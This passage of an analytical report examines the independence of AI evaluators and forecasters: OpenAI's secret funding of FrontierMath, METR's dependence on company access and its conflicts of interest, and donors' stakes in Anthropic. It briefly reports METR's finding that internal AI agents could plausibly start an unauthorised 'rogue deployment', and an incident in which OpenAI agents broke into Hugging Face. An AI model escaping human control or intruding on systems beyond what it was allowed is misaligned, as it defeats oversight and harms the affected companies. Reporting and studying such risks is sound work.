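So OpenAI's figure was probably real, but it came from a version of o3 that customers could not use, and the problems varied more in difficulty than the publicity suggested. Epoch's announcement had quoted the Fields Medal winners Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers on how hard the research-level problems were. After the o3 result, Glazer pointed out that other problems were closer to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A model could therefore solve a quarter of the benchmark without being able to do that share of a research mathematician's work.

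### Did Epoch treat the mathematicians fairly?

Epoch AI's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI in public. By Epoch's own account, the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch later admitted that it had told only those who explicitly asked, and many contributors heard nothing about the funding.

A mathematician who would gladly write problems for a nonprofit that wants to inform the public might refuse to write them for a company that wants a better product, or might ask for a higher fee. According to the LessWrong post, most contributors thought that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch did pay them, and as far as anyone knows OpenAI used the problems only for testing, as they had intended. But the contributors had a right to decide whether to work for OpenAI, and they couldn't do so without knowing it was the client.

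Some people concluded that mathematicians should avoid such contracts. Ericson (2025) proposed public tests without confidentiality agreements in *Open open benchmarks*, part of a discussion among users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. "There's no money in it, but that would be the point," he wrote. But companies could train on a public test, so its scores would soon mean less.

### Should outsiders have trusted it?

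When OpenAI announced the 25.2 percent result, it owned the test, had the answers and had scored its own model. Readers who knew only Epoch's November announcement could easily have thought that an independent nonprofit was in charge of the test.

The economist Paul Romer thought even Glazer trusted OpenAI too much. Glazer had said that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer replied that this is true in science, where a liar's career ends when the lie comes out, but not in a market that one firm may come to dominate, where a lie only has to last until the firm is ahead. He also dismissed the 50 held-back problems as a sham, because OpenAI could read the questions and pay mathematicians to work out the answers, while its rivals saw neither.

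Romer was right about the weakness of the 50. Epoch used a much better safeguard in Tier 4, where it withheld 20 problems completely, including the questions. But Romer was wrong that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch tested the released model three months later and published a score well below OpenAI's. He was closer to right about the held-back problems, since a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* later noticed that results for them did not seem to be public.

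The evidence for his general suspicion of AI companies is mixed. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a test of science questions, itself and found that most of the scores developers had reported closely matched its own. But in 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a public ranking and released a substantially different one. Companies seem more likely to choose flattering test conditions than to invent scores, and flattering conditions are also the best explanation of o3's 25 percent. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of AI benchmarks, sensibly advised readers not to treat OpenAI's gains as general improvements until someone had verified them on new problems.

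Readers in December could not apply that advice because they did not know they needed it. If Epoch had published the terms in November, OpenAI could have announced the same score, and people would have read it as a company's claim about its own product. There is no sign that OpenAI's money changed any result Epoch published, but the secrecy gave outsiders a good reason for distrust, and that distrust has lasted. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) still cites the "FrontierMath scandal" as a warning that benchmarks have become a tool of power.

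### What Epoch changed

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public about industry sponsors and their access to data. In June it conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models. It committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by selling access to any company. It also said it planned to name the funders of any future benchmark on release.

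A month later xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2 percent on Tier 4, partly because technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch published the score even though xAI can't have wanted it. An AI company can therefore pay for honest public measurement if it does not control the test or the announcement.

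The new rules did not change the old contract, so OpenAI still has exclusive access to much of FrontierMath, including part of Tier 4, which came out after Epoch had apologized. Epoch now attaches a notice to the results, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats it. The notice addresses the complaint about secrecy, but rival companies still can't see the problems, and nobody has put the promise about training into a published agreement.

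Repairing the benchmark also cost money. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, made its $70,000 grant to improve a test that largely belonged to a company, though the public also benefited from more accurate scores. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work for OpenAI in 2026. The audit was probably part of the review that led to that June's corrections. If so, OpenAI helped pay for the repairs, as the owner should. In October Epoch began publishing reviews of other organizations' benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

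A newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, best answers the original complaint. Its problems are ones that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so when Epoch adds a problem there is no solution for a sponsor to read. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. The problems are public, and Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* commits Epoch to selling this access on the same terms to every buyer and never exclusively. Buyers must report any success to Epoch and to the mathematician who proposed the problem.

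OpenAI is still the only buyer, so it can check thousands of attempts by itself while everyone else has to send solutions to Epoch AI. This advantage is much smaller than having the answers would be. One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August 2026, Epoch provisionally marked it as solved by AI, with a solution from a team at Anthropic, which had not bought access.

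## Can an evaluator be independent of companies that control its access?

OpenAI controlled FrontierMath because it had paid for the problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. But only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models, and they decide how much it sees and how much of that it may publish.

Many forecasts rely on METR's work, especially its measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the measure's design but calls it a bellwether of AI progress, and the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available. METR can test public models without special permission because anyone can buy access to them. But companies use some models internally before releasing them, and never release others. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research has to see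 what happens inside the companies.

### What METR refuses and what it takes

METR was once willing to take gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By late 2026 its rules barred any gift that an employee of a frontier AI company made or directed. Covering directed gifts matters because rich employees often give through funds that hold their money for charity.

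METR regards independent funding as part of how it keeps its results accurate, and the old limit was very loose. Under that limit, about $35 million of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026 could have come from people whose employers it was assessing. The drawback of the stricter rule is that METR can accept less money from these people while competing with their employers for researchers. According to its *Careers*, METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

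METR accepts help in kind from AI companies. They give it many free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. They also give it access to unreleased models and share confidential information. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could buy some of what it needed with donors' money, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or an interview with the people who trained it.

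To keep this access, METR has to protect the companies' secrets. In February, METR (2026) described a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from checking that work. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. A serious leak could lead the companies to stop cooperating, whatever METR's donors thought.

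### Four companies and a silent exit

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside AI companies might escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four.

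METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment very hard to stop, though METR expected that to change substantially within months.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit reports for approval.

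A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others withdrew. If companies with bad results are the most likely to withdraw, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole, even if everything METR wrote about them is true.

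Participants could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed without any note to readers.

METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It also said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. METR said it still stood by its conclusions.

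A reader who commented on the summary concluded that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The same reader thought METR had dropped unflattering claims to protect its relationships, which is harsher than METR's own account. Any careful editor would cut a claim that is both weakly supported and beside the point. The missing comparisons between companies are more troubling, because a legislator might well want to know which of the four was worst at monitoring its agents, and METR probably knew enough to say something about it. The companies thus influenced which questions METR addressed without paying to do so, but nothing in METR's account suggests that they changed its answer to the question it did address.

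METR expressed fewer reservations when it reported to its donors on the same work. It called the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, and said the depth of access had let it put a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It did not mention the silent exit. METR has to keep both its donors and the companies happy, and donors presumably like to hear that a project succeeded.

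### Disagreeing with Anthropic

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough to use. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR warned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

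Some of the reviews have been critical. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

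Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is probably the best evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome finding without losing access. But Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and might be embarrassed to shut out a critic, which another developer might not mind doing.

The new assessment lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased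 models. METR therefore worked largely from numbers that Anthropic had produced.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

That conflicted with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. By that measure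 the public wording was correct by a margin of 1.5 percent, but most readers would have imagined something well short of double. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

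Only part of this was against Anthropic's interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about the acceleration since September, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. Anthropic had less reason to welcome the suggestion that its public account was less informative than its private one and that it might have missed its own warning sign.

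### What readers could not see

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew more about the gaps than they had in May, but the gaps were very large. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

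| METR publication in 2026 | What the companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withdraw silently, or redact non-public information about themselves | Removed some supporting details, not all of which METR noted |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redacted nothing, but gave comments that led to minor changes |
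| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but used it least. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. A company has little to redact when an evaluator has learned little confidential information. In November, METR knew much more but could share with readers only a small part of what had persuaded it.

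According to METR, Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details could help other companies speed up. That is a serious reason, particularly for people who worry that AI is advancing too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals and could hide something embarrassing. METR did not endorse the explanation, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

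Anthropic does not really dispute this. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. In a letter dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a committee of the British Parliament that it could not have the unredacted report either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

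The access produced knowledge that outsiders could not have obtained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that argument hard to defend. He was glad that Anthropic had allowed the investigation, though he wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest. The assessment led many people to expect rapid self-improvement sooner, he noted, although they have not seen some of the evidence behind it.

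Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast and now works at METR, had objected to this kind of reliance only weeks earlier. Speaking for herself and not METR, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. She thought talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies do not yet make the sort of standardized safety claims that an auditor could find true or false.

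### Job offers and marriages

METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. By a common test, a tie is a conflict if a reasonable outsider would think it could sway someone's judgment, even if it did not. Several of METR's ties would count under that test.

Someone who worked on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to METR's own disclosures, cited in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). METR had correctly stated on a standard checklist that no evaluator was working for the company at the same time. But a person who hopes to be hired has at least as much reason to please a company as one who already works there. METR was right to disclose the talks, though taking that person off the project would have been better, because readers who cannot see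 the main evidence cannot judge whether the conflict mattered.

Bak-Coleman also found that the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR in 2025, and that the report's checklist did not mention his recent job. Bak-Coleman thinks the prospect of future access can influence an evaluation as a job offer can, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR had already conceded a similar point in May.

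Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he had joined after the investigation ended. The timing matters because a later appointment could have influenced the investigation only if somebody had expected it. But the wider complaint is that the people who evaluate AI companies and the people who run them belong to the same small circle, and the timing doesn't resolve that.

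AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been close-knit and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging models. Someone who has trained a large model will know what to ask about training one, and an evaluator with no former colleagues, friends or spouses in the industry would probably have very little expertise. METR could still decide case by case who should stay off a project, as other professions do, but it would need enough staff to replace them.

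### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access like employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

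Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No." METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candor but thought the disclosure understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would usually have to withdraw from its audit, and Gyges thought METR might have to withdraw altogether by that standard. Gyges also argued that METR had too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

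The complaint about staffing is fair, but it is the easiest to fix. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks, which isn't much for a company of Anthropic's size. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team the promised access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. METR has the money to hire more, and it argued years ago that companies' reluctance to share information limited outside oversight more than METR's own capacity did.

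METR's past statements partly support Gyges on authority. Well before Amodei's essay, METR had tried to correct the impression that it audited AI companies. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It has since gained far more access, but it still has no power to compel a company to do anything. Bank supervisors get their authority from law, so a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

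Doing that would harm Anthropic somewhat, because it has publicly promised to work with evaluators and joined other companies in a similar pledge under a White House accord. But the pledge does not oblige it to work with METR in particular. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators and says the company was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. With several evaluators, the public does not depend on one group's judgment, but Anthropic can also replace any one of them more easily.

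In the same announcement, Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, apart from the tokens. It is harder to see how a team that needs Anthropic's computers, offices and internal tools meets the operational part.

Gyges went further and wrote that the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's November reports make that less likely, because a company that wanted an uncritical evaluator would not have wanted it to question whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. But companies can still revoke METR's access as easily as before.

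A new law in Illinois will reduce that problem for some audits. From January 1, 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers won't be able to stop the audits altogether, though they may still be able to switch auditors. If the developers pay for the audits, METR will have to do them for free, leave them to others, or give up its rule against taking the developers' money.

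## Does it matter that donors' fortunes are invested in AI?

METR declines gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, but it accepts money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's itemized gifts, were also early investors in Anthropic. A donor who owns part of an AI company can gain or lose when a forecast changes what people expect of AI, even if the company has no dealings with the forecaster. It is hard to prove the claim, often assumed by critics, that such donors profit from alarm. A shareholder probably has more to fear from a forecast that AI will disappoint than from one that it will be dangerous.

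### The donors' shares

Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post about groups that rate AI companies. Moskovitz also invested early and was a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the stake at $500 million. A year later, by November 2026, it was worth billions.

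The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. It could be Good Ventures or a separate body that has never paid for a forecast. The transfer means the couple won't profit personally from the shares, but a nonprofit has more to give away when its shares rise, and people who run foundations usually want to give away more. Readers of an Epoch report can find out who paid for it, but not whether the funder's budget rises with Anthropic's share price.

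Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and now works at the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list, which is sensible for staff, but the largest stakes belong to donors.

The donors were worried about AI before they owned shares in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Tallinn's investment, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Anthropic did not exist then, so they can't have started worrying in order to promote it. Moskovitz told the Times that they had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that every leading AI company should slow down. His record is consistent with this, though an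 investor who only wanted to make money would have bought the same shares.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Until then, the shares promised as gifts had been hard to sell and had no public price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes where each promise stood after three days of trading.

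| Source of gifts | Estimated value | When the money can move | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced | The company has already put in the shares |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at about $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 | Pledged through a company program |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $53 billion at about $95 | With the employees' gifts | Set out in plan documents |
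| The seven founders | $112 billion at $83 | Up to a year after the listing, with part sooner | "Voluntary, revocable" statements of intent |

The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares has grown quickly. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026. That October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at about twice as much, based on the latest private share price, although no founder had pledged a larger percentage in the meantime.

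The Public Benefit Fund has an even stronger link to the share price. It holds 5 percent of the company, and Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board added the full amount, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to

(846.8 million + 338.7 million) × $124.50 ≈ $148 billion

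A 50 percent rise in the shares could thus more than double the money available to charities.

Most of this money will probably go to causes such as global health, and nobody has said how much will reach forecasters. But forecasting groups are so small that a tiny share would transform them. The holdings in the first three rows were worth about $144 billion together at $87.64 a share. One tenth of one percent of that, about $144 million, is nearly three times the total on Epoch's list of gifts since 2022.

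Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. When Transformer checked in March 2026, several other safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety and MIRI, had published no policy on gifts from such employees. If those groups accept the gifts, METR may have to compete for researchers with organizations that are well funded by employees of the companies it evaluates.

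Coefficient Giving is likely to advise many of the new donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it is preparing for "even larger growth in 2027 and 2028", partly because of the AI boom. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls it a favorite of Anthropic executives. When Smith asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That was right as of 2026, since Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied most of the money, but it could become less accurate if Anthropic's staff take up the offer to give through Coefficient's funds.

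### Do warnings raise or lower the price?

Some critics of the AI industry regard its warnings as advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the heads of AI companies to tobacco executives. It finds opportunism more likely than a secret agreement. On this account, executives kept talking about extinction because they saw how well it worked on politicians and journalists, who could relate to it more easily than to statistical bias. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic could also profit from selling defenses against the kind of attack they warn about. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change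 that?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei talked about risk when he rang the opening bell for Anthropic's shares, and told the audience that "an obsession with safety" was in the company's DNA.

Others think warnings cost the industry money, because frightened voters ask for rules that can delay or forbid products. Leading the Future, a campaign group that aims to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These backers know the industry's finances well, and they evidently expected regulation to be expensive. But their spending doesn't show that they dislike every alarming forecast, since an investor could welcome a prediction that AI will soon do all office work and still fight any law based on it.

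An alarming forecast usually combines two claims, that AI will soon be very capable and that this will be dangerous, and the two affect a share price differently. Suppose a warning persuades investors that AI is more capable than they had thought, which adds 10 percent to a company's value. It also makes them fear a government-ordered pause that would cost the company 40 percent. If *q* is the added chance of a pause, the two effects cancel when

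1.10 × (1 − 0.40*q*) = 1, so *q* ≈ 0.23

The warning benefits shareholders below about 23 percent and costs them money above that. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same forecast could serve as advertising when Congress is ignoring AI, yet lose shareholders money in a year when Congress is drafting bills.

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can look for the effect in share prices, but detecting it will take time. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent on their second day of trading and 1.4 percent on their third, when the Nasdaq index rose about 6 percent. If unrelated news typically moves the shares by five percentage points a day relative to the market, the average effect of *n* warnings has a standard error of 5 ÷ √*n* points. Detecting an effect of one point at two standard errors would take about a hundred warnings. Comparing companies would help more. Fear of regulation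 should lower all AI shares, and excitement about capability should raise them all. If warnings mainly make Anthropic look like the careful company, its shares should rise relative to its rivals'.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), which was mocking them for it. Many of them were about to become rich from shares in those companies. Their request is some evidence against the advertising theory, at least as an account of what these employees want. It isn't decisive, because signing a statement takes little effort and a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead.

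Under both theories, claims about danger are what matter to investors. A forecast that AI progress is about to stall would hurt shareholders under either theory, since it would neither create excitement nor give a reason to buy protection. So if donors' shares influence forecasts, the bias is most likely toward fast progress. METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the low score that Epoch published for OpenAI's o3, would have been unwelcome to shareholders because they suggested slower progress. Both groups had donors who had owned Anthropic shares for years, and they published the results anyway.

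### If the shares fall

The fund, the employees' pledges and the match lost about $12 billion in value over three days of trading. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, so the loss equals about six years of its giving at that rate. Before the listing, Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example was Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Redwood already had that grant, so her point applies better to future funding.

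Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and thought it was, if anything, too low. An 80 percent fall from the $87.64 price would leave about $29 billion of the $144 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. Moskovitz's older fortune came from Facebook. Its parent company, Meta, also develops AI, so any Meta shares the couple still own would add to the risk.

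Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this may not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had crashed. That may be true of research on controlling very advanced systems, but it is less convincing for work that measures trends. After a crash, people would want to know whether AI had stopped improving or investors had merely paid too much for it, and they could not learn this from share prices. They could easily misread the fall in AI shares, as many readers of *The Limits to Growth* misread the fall in oil prices. Forecasters with several years of grant money in the bank could correct that mistake, but those counting on next year's gift of shares might be laying off staff.

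When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, nonprofits in this field that had relied on promised grants from its foundation did not get them. FTX had also bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares. Fortune (2025) reports that they sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers. Money from Anthropic's employees is safer in one way, since courts won't take back gifts of honestly earned shares. But nonprofits can't spend pledged money until they receive it, and Anthropic's founders may revoke their pledges.

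### Forecasters who own AI shares

Epoch AI invests some of its own money in the companies it studies. It says it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and that any gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". The stocks serve as a hedge, since they would help pay for the extra work if AI advanced quickly and Epoch had more to measure, and would lose value if AI stalled and it had less to do. The hedge works less well if AI stocks crash while AI continues to improve.

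The holdings also give Epoch a small financial stake in its own findings. A report that developers will need far more chips than expected could raise the price of chip stocks, including any that Epoch owns. Because the holdings are diversified, Epoch would gain little from any one report. The disclosure lets readers take this stake into account, though they could do so more accurately if Epoch said how much it holds.

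The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has far more at stake. A former OpenAI researcher, he published a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress in 2024 and now runs an investment fund built on similar expectations. In January 2025 he also gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. His fund loses money if it misjudges AI, which gives him a good reason to be right that Herman Kahn's corporate subscribers never gave Kahn. It also gives him a reason to persuade others, because the fund gains if readers believe his forecast and buy shares it already owns, whether or not the forecast comes true. The two motives would diverge if he ever reduced his bets on AI while still telling the public to expect rapid progress. Comparing his published forecasts with his fund's trades, date by date, would give better evidence of his motives than anything he could say about them.

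### The charge of "propaganda money"

In the 1970s, critics of the Club of Rome called it a rich men's plot against growth. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against AI's critics in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in the effective altruism movement. As evidence that their "propaganda money" had an effect, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

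Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Her finding that the money is concentrated is based on documents, and Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. But her map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as groups that campaign for a moratorium. The total counts grants to study how language models work along with grants to lobby for banning them, so it cannot measure how much money went to propaganda.

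The poll also doesn't show that grants changed anyone's mind, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz spends in them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That was a good answer in 2025, but it is weaker now, because by September 2026 a *Politico* poll had found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The donors may have persuaded people, or people may have been reacting to events such as the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

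The largest totals are the least reliable. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* account of a study by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, which counted $5.9 billion spent by a network around Coefficient and another $37.8 billion pledged. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's early estimate of what Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away. If that is where it came from, the study treated every dollar the founders might ever give, including to malaria charities, as money for AI "doomers". The $5.9 billion also looks too large to be about AI alone. By the funder bulletin's estimate, Coefficient and the other listed donors together gave less than $600 million for AI safety in 2025. At that rate, $5.9 billion would have taken them about ten years to spend, so the total probably includes Coefficient's grants for all causes, including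 at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium.

Sacks himself held more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while shaping policy on both, according to a New York Times report summarized by Gizmodo (2025). Those investments don't make him wrong about AI, any more than Moskovitz's shares make Moskovitz wrong. Adelstein defended the donors with the same argument, saying that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

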